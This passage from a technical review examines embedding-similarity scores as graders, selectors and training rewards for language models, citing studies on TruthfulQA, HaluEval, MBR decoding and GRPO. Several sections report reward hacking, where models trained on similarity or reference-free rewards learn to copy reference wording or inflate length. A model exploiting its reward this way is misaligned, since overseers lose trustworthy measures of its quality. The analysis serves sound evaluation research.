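The loss is zero only when the right answer scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one. If a wrong answer scores 0.91 and a right one 0.85, the loss is 0.26. Unlike the negatives in a random batch, these wrong answers are all on the right subject and are mistakes that a language model made by itself.

Hoche and colleagues put the encoder into seven existing methods for estimating uncertainty and tested them on six other models. The encoder improved 120 of 126 results. For the best method, the AUROC for predicting wrong answers rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Leaving out the question lowered this AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742, a small drop that occurred in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training pairs, and about a fifth came from the question.

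None of these figures measures grading against a reference. A model that repeats the same mistake in every sample looks certain, so even a perfect encoder would score an AUROC below 1 in this test. But the encoder compares two answers to the same question, as a grader does, and takes at most 0.04 seconds per question, compared with over a second for the cross-encoders. It would be worth testing as a grader, at least for short factual answers like those it was trained on.

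### Choosing on one's own answers

An evaluator has to choose the embedding model and cut-off using labelled answers from the task itself, because neither a leaderboard nor a default value can settle the choice. A workable procedure follows.

1. Collect a few hundred answers from the models to be graded, and have people who know the subject mark each one right or wrong. Two people should mark some of the same answers, to show how often they disagree.
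2. Set aside about half for the final test. Split by question, so that answers to one question never fall on both sides. If possible, take the test questions from a different writer or a later date, since Frias's second repair looked good until the texts came from a new session.
3. For some of the references, write all four kinds of answer in the two-by-two design. Change names, figures and obligations as well as adding negations. Frias found no pair with shared wording and opposite meaning in the test suites of four software components.
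4. Shortlist two or three embedding models that accept the longest answers in full, and add a word-overlap score for comparison. Fix the prefix, vector length and model version before computing anything.
5. Calculate AUROC separately for answers with high and low word overlap, and for short and long ones. Drop any model that is near 0.5 in a group that matters.
6. Choose the cut-off on the first half of the answers, according to what each kind of error costs.
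7. Apply it unchanged to the second half, and report the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

For step 6, let π be the share of answers that are right, a the cost of accepting a wrong answer and b the cost of rejecting a right one. The expected cost per answer is

a · (1 − π) · (false acceptance rate) + b · π · (false rejection rate)

As an invented example, suppose 80% of answers are right and a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection. A cut-off with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10% has a weighted error of 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.38. A stricter cut-off with rates of 10% and 25% has a weighted error of 0.30, so it is better. If both errors are equally bad, the weighted errors are 0.14 and 0.22, and the first cut-off is better.

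If the best cut-off differs a lot between the groups in step 5, no single value will work well. The evaluator can instead accept answers with very high scores, reject those with very low scores and send the rest to a person. This works only if the test shows few wrong answers among the highest scores, because near-copies of the reference with a wrong fact also score high.

The number of wrong answers in the test limits how precisely it can estimate the false acceptance rate. If 10 out of 100 wrong answers pass, the actual rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. If none of them pass, it could still be about 3%. The estimate also applies only to the embedding model and settings tested, so a new version of the model requires a new cut-off.

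## Wrong answers that models gave

Researchers have used several datasets of language model answers, labeled right or wrong, to see how often a similarity score accepts real mistakes. However, some of these datasets include false answers that the model was asked to write.

### False references as well as true ones

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They expected language models to repeat these misconceptions because the models had learned from text that contains them. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered, "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis." One true reference answer is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot."

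A score based on that reference alone would be higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one. The wrong answer and the reference each have eleven words and share seven, so the word-level F1 is 0.64. The correct answer, "Nothing", gets 0.17.

Lin and colleagues therefore wrote false references for every question too. For an answer a, with true references T and false references F, their score is

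score(a) = max over t in T of sim(a, t) − max over f in F of sim(a, f)

A positive score means the answer is closer to a true reference than to any false one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the false reference is "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you will develop arthritis." GPT-3's answer shares ten of its eleven words, so F1 is 0.91 and the score is 0.64 − 0.91, or −0.27. "Nothing" shares no words with the false reference, so its score stays at 0.17. Words repeated from the question raise both similarities, so the subtraction removes most of their effect and leaves the part where the truth and the misconception differ. This works well against a fluent falsehood that somebody expected and wrote down, but an unexpected mistake may be no closer to the false references than to the true ones.

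For the similarity function, Lin and colleagues tried ROUGE and BLEURT, a network trained to predict human ratings of how well two texts match. They also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model as a judge. The table gives the share of answers on which each method agreed with their own true-or-false labels:

| Answers from | Calling everything false | ROUGE | BLEURT | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
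| GPT-3 175B | 0.796 | 0.890 | 0.908 | 0.962 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging truth | 0.419 | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.951 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging falsehood | 0.875 | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.936 |
| A person | 0.06 | 0.717 | 0.721 | 0.895 |

Most of GPT-3's answers were false, so calling all of them false would agree with 0.796 of the labels, compared with 0.908 for BLEURT. In the third row, both similarity scores agreed with fewer labels than calling every answer false would.

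The last row is the most worrying for a grader, because BLEURT rejected at least 23% of the person's true answers. The person's answers were 94% true, and BLEURT disagreed with the label on 27.9% of them. False answers that it accepted can account for at most 6 percentage points of that disagreement, so the rest must be true answers that it rejected. A likely reason is that the person answered in their own words, while GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in much the same form as the false references.

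The judge had an advantage because its training data covered all 817 questions, including the reference answers. Lin and colleagues held out the model family they were testing but not the questions, so the judge's score of 0.895 is weak evidence of how it would do on a new subject.

Style may also have helped the similarity scores. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) trained a simple classifier on embeddings of TruthfulQA's true and false answers, and it separated them with an AUROC of 0.731. Marín attributes this to writing style, since the true answers are longer and more hedged. A score that compares an answer with both sets could favour a cautious tone for the same reason.

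### One cut-off for five systems

Most graders have only correct reference answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested that situation on answers from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bing Chat and FiD, a small model that answers from retrieved passages. Each system answered 3,020 questions that people had typed into Google and 1,938 trivia questions. The researchers labelled every answer by hand, and a second person agreed with the labels more than 95% of the time.

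To get a verdict from BERTScore, they put the question in front of both the answer and the reference and accepted the answer if the score reached 0.5. They chose this cut-off as "the most natural choice", without tuning it. For comparison, they accepted an answer if it contained the reference word for word (for FiD, if it matched exactly), and they also asked GPT-3.5 for a verdict. Their counts for the Google questions give these error rates:

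| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Verdicts that match the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, cut-off 0.5 | 52% | 20% | 71% |
| Reference found in the answer | 4% | 20% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 20% | 82% |

BERTScore had a much higher false acceptance rate than the other two, but it wasn't more lenient towards right answers, since all three rejected about a fifth of them. About 72% of the answers were right, so accepting every answer would have matched the labels slightly more often than BERTScore did.

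The score still carried some information, since right answers passed 28 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That gap is larger than the one Frias found for LlamaIndex's cut-off on constructed texts. An answer that passed had an 80% chance of being right, compared with 72% among all answers.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type. Only 1–6% were irrelevant, depending on the system. Most were on the right subject but contained inaccurate information. Embeddings work well for detecting irrelevant text, but on questions like these, detecting it catches very few mistakes.

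The error rates also differ between systems, as one can work out from the published precision and recall:

| System | Average length in tokens | Right, by hand | Accepted by BERTScore | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 5 | 69% | 83% | 62% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 66% | 71% | 52% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 42 | 73% | 72% | 48% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 79% | 75% | 46% | 18% |
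| Bing Chat | 50 | 80% | 65% | 43% | 30% |

People ranked Bing Chat first and FiD fourth, whereas BERTScore ranked FiD first and Bing Chat last. Averaging over 3,020 questions didn't correct this, because the error consistently favours one style of answer. The references and FiD's answers are a few words long. Bing Chat usually added an explanation, which lowers BERTScore's precision even when the explanation is true. In a sample of BERTScore's errors on Bing Chat, Wang and colleagues attributed 26% to extra detail and 39% to paraphrasing.

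BLEURT did better as a grader. On the Google questions, it graded all five systems better than accepting every answer as correct would have, but its lead was 15.5 points for FiD and only 2.9 for Bing Chat.

The labels also have a weakness, since they record only whether an answer agrees with the reference. Wang and colleagues kept references that contained factual errors and graded against them. One such reference says "film" in answer to whether *Star Wars* was a book or a movie first. When asked where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, a model that answered "the East Side of town" was marked incorrect because the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Bing Chat gave both and was marked correct. Some of the "wrong" answers that BERTScore accepted may therefore have been right.

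### Setting the cut-off to catch 95% of hallucinations

Wang and colleagues picked their cut-off by convention. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, instead used conformal prediction to derive cut-offs from labelled data. The task was to detect hallucinations, defined here as fluent statements that the source documents given to the model don't support. Sinha compared each answer with those documents, not with a reference answer.

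The score is the average of three measures of how poorly the documents support an answer. The first is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any document. The second comes from a network trained to judge whether one text implies another, and the third is the share of the answer's words that have no similar word in the documents. A higher score means less support. The calibration then has four steps:

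1. Collect around 600 known hallucinations and compute the score of each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For n hallucinations and a permitted miss rate α, take the score at position (n + 1)α, rounded up, as the cut-off. With 600 hallucinations and α = 0.05, that is the 31st lowest.
3. Flag every new answer whose score is at or above the cut-off. If new hallucinations resemble the old ones, a new score is equally likely to fall at any position among them, so the cut-off catches about 95%. (For a strict guarantee the position should be rounded down, but the difference is only about 0.2 points here.)
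4. Apply the same cut-off to faithful answers and count how many it flags by mistake.

The guarantee concerns only the hallucinations. A detector that flags every answer satisfies it perfectly, so the useful result is the one from step 4:

| Collection | Source of the wrong answers | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Right answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
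| HaluEval | ChatGPT, instructed to write false answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models doing ordinary tasks | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect, as random answers were in *RECOM*. On HaluEval, the cut-off was useless. The result was still 100% with cosine similarity alone, and with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as the embedding model.

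Two of the other figures are based on few faithful answers. RAGTruth had 65 in the test, which gives a 95% interval of 77–95%. Of WikiBio's 238 biographies, 92% contain hallucinations, which leaves about 19 faithful ones. Even if the test included all of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Sinha contrasts the 100% false positive rate on HaluEval with 7% for a judge (11% in an appendix). The paper often calls the judge GPT-4, but it was the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The comparison isn't like for like, because the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that a looser cut-off with the same catch rate would still flag about 78% of faithful answers, so the judge's advantage is real.

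Flagging 78% of faithful answers is worse than chance, since flagging 67% of all answers at random would flag only 67% of the faithful ones. The score also did worse than chance at stricter settings. For example, the cut-off that caught 80.6% of hallucinations flagged 90.2% of faithful answers. Some of HaluEval's false answers evidently resemble the source more than almost any of the right ones do.

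The published averages are higher for hallucinations on both WikiBio (0.162 against 0.066) and HaluEval (0.332 against 0.302), so they don't support Sinha's further claim that the scores on the two datasets run in opposite directions. The datasets differ in the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores. On HaluEval, the gap is 0.03 and the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.12.

These percentages do not carry over directly to grading against a reference answer. A source document is usually much longer than the answer, so a correct answer of one or two words may resemble it only weakly. A reference answer similar in length to the model's answer would remove some of that disadvantage. In both settings, though, an answer can use the right material and still get the fact wrong.

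### Errors written to order

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on instruction, though Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a supporting passage, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The false answer was to be only about five words longer than the right one. A second prompt had ChatGPT choose the better of two versions it had written, to keep the more plausible one. In one example, the right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

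This procedure selects for errors that a similarity score is likely to miss. Sinha examined 30 of the false answers by hand and found that 87% were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, which is roughly what the instructions had asked for. Some of the answers may also be true, because one of the four methods that Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT was to answer too generally or too specifically.

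The benchmark also includes spontaneous errors. Li and colleagues had people check ChatGPT's ordinary replies to 5,000 queries, and 977 (19.5%) contained a hallucination. This overstates the usual rate because they had chosen queries for which three sampled replies were least similar by BERTScore. Sinha used a different part of the benchmark, which pairs right answers with false ones.

Marín reports a result on HaluEval that seems to contradict Sinha's. The cosine similarity between question and answer separated right answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.941. But in a sample of 500 pairs, the right and false answers to the same question had an average cosine of only 0.104 with all-mpnet-base-v2, not far above the 0.03 that Nikiema and colleagues got for unrelated texts with the same model. That is surprisingly low for two answers to one question, especially after a step meant to keep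 the most plausible false answer. Code that matched false answers with the wrong questions would produce figures like these, so the 0.941 is weak evidence until someone repeats the result.

Marín's own data is more useful for grading. It consists of 212 questions on subjects such as programming, finance and medicine, each with a verified answer. A non-expert wrote false answers from memory, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false ones on request. Treating the verified answer as the reference gives these average cosines:

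| Embedding model | The person's false answers | Claude's false answers |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gte-small | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Claude's average false answer would pass a cut-off of 0.8 with all four embedding models, and the person's average false answer would pass with two. Marín collected no correct paraphrases, so the data can't be used to check whether correct answers would score even higher.

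The person's mistakes suggest in which subjects the right answer is hardest to pick out. Asked about the SQL command GROUP BY, the person described a way of splitting queries across machines, in the same format and technical language as the right answer. Asked about the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they described protein folding and used vocabulary from a different field. Using the cosine similarity between question and answer, Marín picked out the right answer in 88% of cases for subjects like CRISPR and 57% for subjects like GROUP BY. Guessing would be right in 50% of cases.

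### Whether more fluent models make it worse

Sinha argues that the blind spot grows as models improve. GPT-3 invented facts that moved its biographies away from the source, whereas newer models, trained on human feedback, make mistakes that stay close to it. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) similarly argue that the fluency of modern models makes their errors harder to detect than the obvious nonsense of early ones, but they don't measure this.

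The argument is plausible, but Sinha's comparison can't establish it. It compares biographies that GPT-3 wrote without being asked to make errors with short answers that ChatGPT was asked to make false, so the task, length and instructions differ as well as the model. On RAGTruth, where several models did the same kinds of tasks, 89% of faithful answers from OpenAI's models were flagged, compared with 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral. With 65 faithful answers in total, these differences are too small to be meaningful.

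Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. BERTScore accepted 62% of FiD's wrong answers but only 46% of GPT-4's and 43% of Bing Chat's. Longer answers probably explain much of the difference, since length lowers the score whether or not an answer is right.

Replies from newer models can be similar to a reference without being right. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models to say in about 150 words what they knew about 4,685 people, tools and other named things. A language-model judge checked whether each reply contained at least one specific, true fact that the prompt hadn't supplied. The researchers also computed the cosine similarity between each reply and a reference of 100–200 words. The similarity averaged 0.88 for the 84,518 replies that passed the check and 0.80 for the 43,831 that failed it without refusing to answer.

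The two groups' scores overlap so heavily that Li and Shi found no usable cut-off. LlamaIndex's default of 0.8 equals the average score of the failed replies, so it would accept roughly half of them if their scores were spread evenly around that average. The worst cases were confident, entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. A made-up career in the right subfield still reads much like the real one. The failed group also includes replies that only restated the prompt or stayed vague, so not every failed reply was false.

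Recent models still make many mistakes when they have to write the answer themselves. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave medical exam questions to fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the answer options to 50.9% without them, when Claude Sonnet 5 compared the free-text answers with the answer key.

The embedding similarity between a wrong answer and the reference probably depends on the form of the reference as well as on the model. An exam key can be as short as the name of a drug or a diagnosis, and a wrong answer then replaces nearly all of it. A false biography keeps the name, profession and usual structure but changes other facts. None of these studies isolated the effect of fluency, which would require giving old and new models the same questions, holding answer length constant and collecting only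 spontaneous errors.

Better models do reduce the value of such a grader in a simpler way, even if its error rates stay the same. Take BERTScore's overall rates on the Google questions, 52% of wrong answers accepted and 20% of right ones rejected. If a share π of a model's answers is right, the share of correct verdicts is

0.80π + 0.48(1 − π)

If every answer is accepted, the share of correct verdicts is π, the share of right answers. At π = 0.6, the grader gives 67% correct verdicts, against 60% for accepting everything. The two are equal at about π = 0.71, and at π = 0.9 the grader gets 77% against 90%. Out of every 100 answers at π = 0.9, the grader rejects 18 right ones and catches about 5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is nearly four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

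## What happens when similarity selects or trains

Errors in the similarity score matter more when it is used to select the answer a user receives or to train a model than when it is used only to evaluate answers. Selection and training both favor high-scoring answers, and an answer can score high because it is correct or because it copies the wording of the reference.

Much of a high score can be error. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. If a system takes the highest-scoring of 30 answers, that answer will score about 6.5 points above average, but only about 0.65 of those points will come from quality. The choice still beats picking at random, because the errors are unrelated to quality. The errors of a similarity score are more harmful, because a wrong answer that closely copies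 the reference scores high for its wording, and a longer search can turn up more such answers.

### Picking the answer most like the others

A system that chooses among samples often has no reference, because the question is new. Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) gets around this by using the samples as references for one another. The model answers the same prompt N times, and the system returns the answer yᵢ with the highest value of

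(1/N) Σⱼ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here sim can be any measure that compares a candidate with a reference. With cosine similarity the formula becomes simpler. If each answer's embedding eᵢ has length 1 and m is the average of all the embeddings, then

(1/N) Σⱼ eᵢ · eⱼ = eᵢ · m

The system therefore returns the answer whose embedding points closest to the average direction. This is the most typical answer, which is a good choice only if typical answers are good.

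In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared several measures on five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 answers per prompt. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. GPT-4o compares each chosen answer with one by GPT-4, and the win rate is corrected for length. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always taking the most probable next token.

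| How the system chose the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|
| MBR with a language-model judge | +3.6 |
| The same judge, scoring each answer alone | +1.7 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.5 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 (shared words) | +1.3 |
| MBR with cosine similarity of embeddings | −1.4 |
| The longest answer | −3.5 |

Selecting answers by embedding similarity gave worse results than not selecting. Wu and colleagues suspect that embedding models, trained to tell texts apart at a high level, miss the finer differences between similar answers. All 30 answers came from one model responding to one prompt, so nearly all were on the right subject, and embeddings are best at separating texts by subject. The embedding model also tended to pick longer answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations whose scores are not corrected for length, selecting by embedding similarity raised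 the score by 0.03 on a ten-point scale, while MBR with the judge raised it by 0.28.

The result depends on the embedding model. On the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, SFR-Embedder (the one in the table) lost 1.45 points and NV-Embed lost 0.5, but a model from Nomic gained 1.6, close to the 1.85 for ROUGE-1. A Nomic model also did little better than guessing in Frias's audit of a production system, so a model can evidently pick typical answers well without being able to recognise a reversed statement.

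### When the samples share a mistake

Agreement between samples is useful evidence of correctness if correct answers resemble each other and wrong ones differ. But when agreement is measured by similarity, a system can select a wrong answer even if most of the samples are correct. Suppose a model gives three correct answers in quite different words, each with a similarity of 0.80 to every other answer. Two wrong answers repeat a misconception in almost the same sentence, so they score 0.98 with each other and 0.80 with the rest. Leaving out each answer's comparison with itself, the correct answers average 0.80 and the wrong ones average (0.98 + 3 × 0.80)/4, or 0.845. A system that selects the answer with the highest average therefore returns a wrong one.

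In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro translate each sentence 128 times. In one Chinese text, a buyer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX, a network trained to predict human ratings of translations, chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. A human rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy, while the greedy translation got none. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR favours a fluent error when many samples contain it, because MetricX compares the translations only with each other and not with the source.

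They also found that selecting translations by a measure inflates scores on that measure. Choosing by MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66, but the character-overlap score chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. Evaluating with a different neural measure didn't solve the problem, because related measures also tended to rate the selected translations above the greedy ones. When human raters marked 400 passages in each of six language pairs, selection by a single measure did not generally beat greedy decoding, and it was significantly worse in four combinations of measure and language pair.

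Combining measures helped. When the system ranked the samples by several measures and chose the one with the best average rank, human raters preferred that sample to the greedy decoding output by a significant margin. Kovacs and colleagues think this works because the measures have different biases.

Most of these measures are trained on ratings, so the size of the effect may not carry over to embedding cosine. Selecting with YiSi, the measure in the study most similar to BERTScore, raised the YiSi score only from 84.3 to 85.0, and YiSi wasn't included in the human evaluation. But a developer who selects answers by any score, including embedding similarity, can't use the same score to show that the selection improved them.

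Selection can also supply training data. Wu and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers that MBR with the judge had ranked as better and worse. Llama-2-13B then gained 7.1 points on AlpacaEval with ordinary greedy decoding, without having to generate 30 answers per prompt. If the measure used for selection is biased, the model can learn that bias in training.

### How GRPO turns small gaps into strong pressure

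GRPO uses the score directly. It turns the reward rᵢ of each answer in a prompt's group into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable.

In the following invented group, the reward is the similarity to a reference:

| Answer | Similarity | Advantage |
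|---|---|---|
| Wrong near-copy of the reference | 0.96 | +1.7 |
| Correct, in other words | 0.83 | −0.3 |
| Correct, in other words | 0.80 | −0.8 |
| Correct, in other words | 0.81 | −0.6 |

The four answers' similarity scores average 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.064. Training makes the wrong answer more probable and the three correct answers less probable, although every answer scored at least 0.80.

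The size of the gaps hardly matters. If one multiplies all the rewards by a positive number a and adds a constant b, the advantages stay the same:

(arᵢ + b − ar̄ − b) / (aσ) = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Similarities of 0.861, 0.848, 0.845 and 0.846 would therefore produce the same advantages as those in the table. A difference of about a hundredth, which a human grader would ignore and a change of phrasing could cause, affects training as much as a difference ten times as large. The formula also implies that rescaling a similarity reward has no effect unless the reward has other parts, because rescaling then changes their relative weight.

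Most training set-ups include a brake, a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the simplest version, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. The best possible model then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

where p₀ is the original probability. Take β = 0.05, the value in *Shaping Explanations*, and a wrong near-copy that scores 0.15 higher than the correct answers. Its odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. If such near-copies made up 2% of the original answers, they would make up 29% of the new ones. GRPO's division by σ changes the exact numbers, and a short training run may stop well before this point.

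### Explanations for a medical entrance exam

The best result for an embedding reward comes from *Shaping Explanations*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain multiple-choice answers for Italy's medical-school entrance exam. The references were step-by-step explanations by tutors. Training began with textbooks and worked examples, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO with six answers per question. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model computed each answer's similarity to the reference.

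With g for the embedding of the model's explanation, t for the tutor's and m for the average embedding of a random set of explanations, the reward was

4 · [ cos(g, t) − cos(g, m) ]

Subtracting the baseline spreads out the values and also leaves the model little to gain from writing an explanation that would suit any question. A constant baseline would cancel in GRPO, but this one depends on g and is higher when g resembles explanations in general. Suppose a vague explanation has a similarity of 0.80 to the reference and 0.78 to the average, and a specific one has 0.84 and 0.70. Their raw similarities to the reference differ by only 0.04, but their rewards are 0.08 and 0.56.

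The researchers trained other versions with ROUGE-L or a language-model judge in place of the similarity. Three language models then compared the explanations in pairs, and the results gave each version an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| GRPO with similarity | 1554 |
| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Textbooks and worked examples, no GRPO | 1485 |
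| GRPO with a language-model judge | 1481 |
| Baseline model | 1467 |

On the usual Elo scale, the similarity reward's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons, and its 74-point lead over the judge-based reward means winning about 60%. The similarity reward was also much cheaper than the judge, and its results varied less.

The versions trained with similarity, ROUGE-L and the judge were almost equally accurate, choosing the right option in 58.1%, 58.0% and 58.0% of cases, compared with 46.5% for the baseline model. The similarity reward therefore seems to have improved the explanations without improving accuracy more than the other rewards did. However, only language models rated the explanations, and the test questions covered only logic, mathematics and physics.

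Besides the similarity reward, the model earned 1 point for an exactly matching final answer, and further rewards for the required format and a non-empty reasoning block. Suppose the wrong near-copy in the invented group ends with the wrong option, the other three answers end with the right one, and the baseline is the same for all. Multiplying the similarities by four and adding 1 for each right option changes the advantages to −1.7, +0.9, +0.3 and +0.5. The near-copy is now the only answer that training discourages. With these weights, an answer with the wrong option scores higher than one with the right option only if its baseline-adjusted similarity is more than 0.25 higher.

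That protection covers only the final option. An explanation can reach the right option through a false step and still receive the same exact-match reward. *Shaping Explanations* acknowledges that the reward model "could still be gamed in unforeseen ways." Its results support using a similarity reward for explanations when the final answer can be checked separately, but they give weaker support for using one on open-ended questions, which usually have no option to check.

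### Teaching a model Tibetan

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used similarity to teach Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They wanted to keep the model from getting worse at languages it already knew, which usually happens when a model is taught a new language from limited data.

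The model first copied 5,000 examples, so that it could produce usable text at all. It then trained with GRPO on the remaining data. For a similarity s to the reference and a floor τ, the reward was

0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

The floor, τ, was roughly the level the model had reached after the first stage. If τ were 0.56, a similarity of 0.50 would give a reward of 0, and a similarity of 0.78 would give a reward of 0.5. The floor keeps the model from learning from differences between poor answers. The rescaling gives similarity more weight relative to a second reward, which is 1 if the output keeps to one language and 0 if it mixes languages.

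Zhang and colleagues compared this model with one that learned by copying all the reference texts:

| Measure | Translation, similarity reward | Translation, copying | Headlines, similarity reward | Headlines, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference | 0.716 | 0.828 | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Comparisons won, judged by GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 59.2% | 51.2% | 35.1% |
| Chinese reading comprehension | 47.0 | 41.8 | 45.1 | 44.2 |

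Copying clearly won on translation, and the similarity reward won on headlines, plausibly because a translation has to preserve one particular meaning, while an article can have many good headlines. On headlines, the judge preferred the model whose output was slightly less similar to the references, so similarity did not predict its preference.

The similarity reward preserved more of the model's Chinese ability than copying did, especially after translation training, but the reward may not be the cause. The GRPO stage used a learning rate 40 times lower than copying and went through the data once instead of three times. Smaller updates tend to preserve more of a model's existing abilities, whatever the reward. A fair test would use equally small updates for both methods.

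The language check was necessary because without it, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese during training. Zhang and colleagues explain that a multilingual embedding model may score mixed text highly because the text keeps its meaning. Their results don't fit this explanation well. When they rewarded similarity and BLEU without the language check, similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.23. A model that had learned to exploit the similarity reward should have ended higher, so the reason training failed without the check is unclear.

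Adding BLEU to the similarity and language rewards also lowered the final similarity, from 0.72 to 0.62. That comparison favours the similarity reward, because the researchers used similarity both to train the model and to measure the outcome.

### Training on BERTScore

BERTScore did worse as a reward in Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They built an alternative, PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter network that reads the reference and the answer together. They trained it on about 19,000 answers rated for quality from 1 to 5, so it estimates how good an answer is rather than how similar it is to the reference.

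Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on questions from Reddit, general instructions and prompts for longer texts. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5:

| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Larger reward model, no reference | 3.79 | 3.99 |

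Training on BERTScore made both models worse by this measure. The smaller model's share of answers rated 4 or higher fell from 39% to 6.5%.

The references were probably part of the problem. The smaller model's score dropped most on the Reddit questions, from 3.61 to 2.34. A model of the same size trained to copy the references scored 2.18 on these questions, and Li and colleagues note that many Reddit answers are casual, low-quality or wrong. Training with BERTScore may have moved the model towards these references, as intended. In Chang and colleagues' study, where strong language models wrote the references, BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU as a reward. But a model trained with PrefBERT, using the same Reddit references, scored 4.10 on the Reddit questions, so a scorer trained on quality ratings can evidently make better use of a poor reference.

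Human ratings were less dramatic and did not show that training on BERTScore made the larger model worse. Four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the model names. They gave the larger model 3.21 before training, 3.23 after training on BERTScore and 3.36 after training on PrefBERT. The last figure may be too low, since it is below the model's average on each of the three datasets (3.50, 3.55 and 3.60). The researchers did not rate the smaller model, which was the one that collapsed in GPT-4's evaluation.

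People also disagreed with GPT-4 about the reward model that uses no reference. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 710 words per answer, compared with 258 for the one trained with PrefBERT, and people rated its answers only 2.55. A model can therefore exploit its reward even when the reward uses no reference, and a language-model judge may reward the same excess length.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, used BERTScore as one of four rewards for a model that watches a film clip and replies in character. The other three rewards covered the description of the scene, the usefulness of the reasoning and the format. With all four weights at 1.0, the model scored 74.1 for visual grounding and 70.5 for staying in character. With the BERTScore weight at 1.2, these scores fell to 71.4 and 67.3. They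 conclude that too much emphasis on similarity led the model to match the surface of the reference replies.

That is a large effect for such a small change in weight, and some of it could be chance because the main results come from one training run each. But the method gives similarity a lot of influence because it divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding the rewards together. BERTScore therefore has its full weight even when the replies' scores differ by only a few thousandths.

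### Higher similarity, less useful text

*DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer conflict between similarity and usefulness, although on a different task. The researchers trained a model to write artificial documents resembling a private collection, so that others could use them without seeing the originals. The reward was an artificial document's average embedding similarity to all the documents in the collection, and the method can add random noise to this average for privacy. Training used PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

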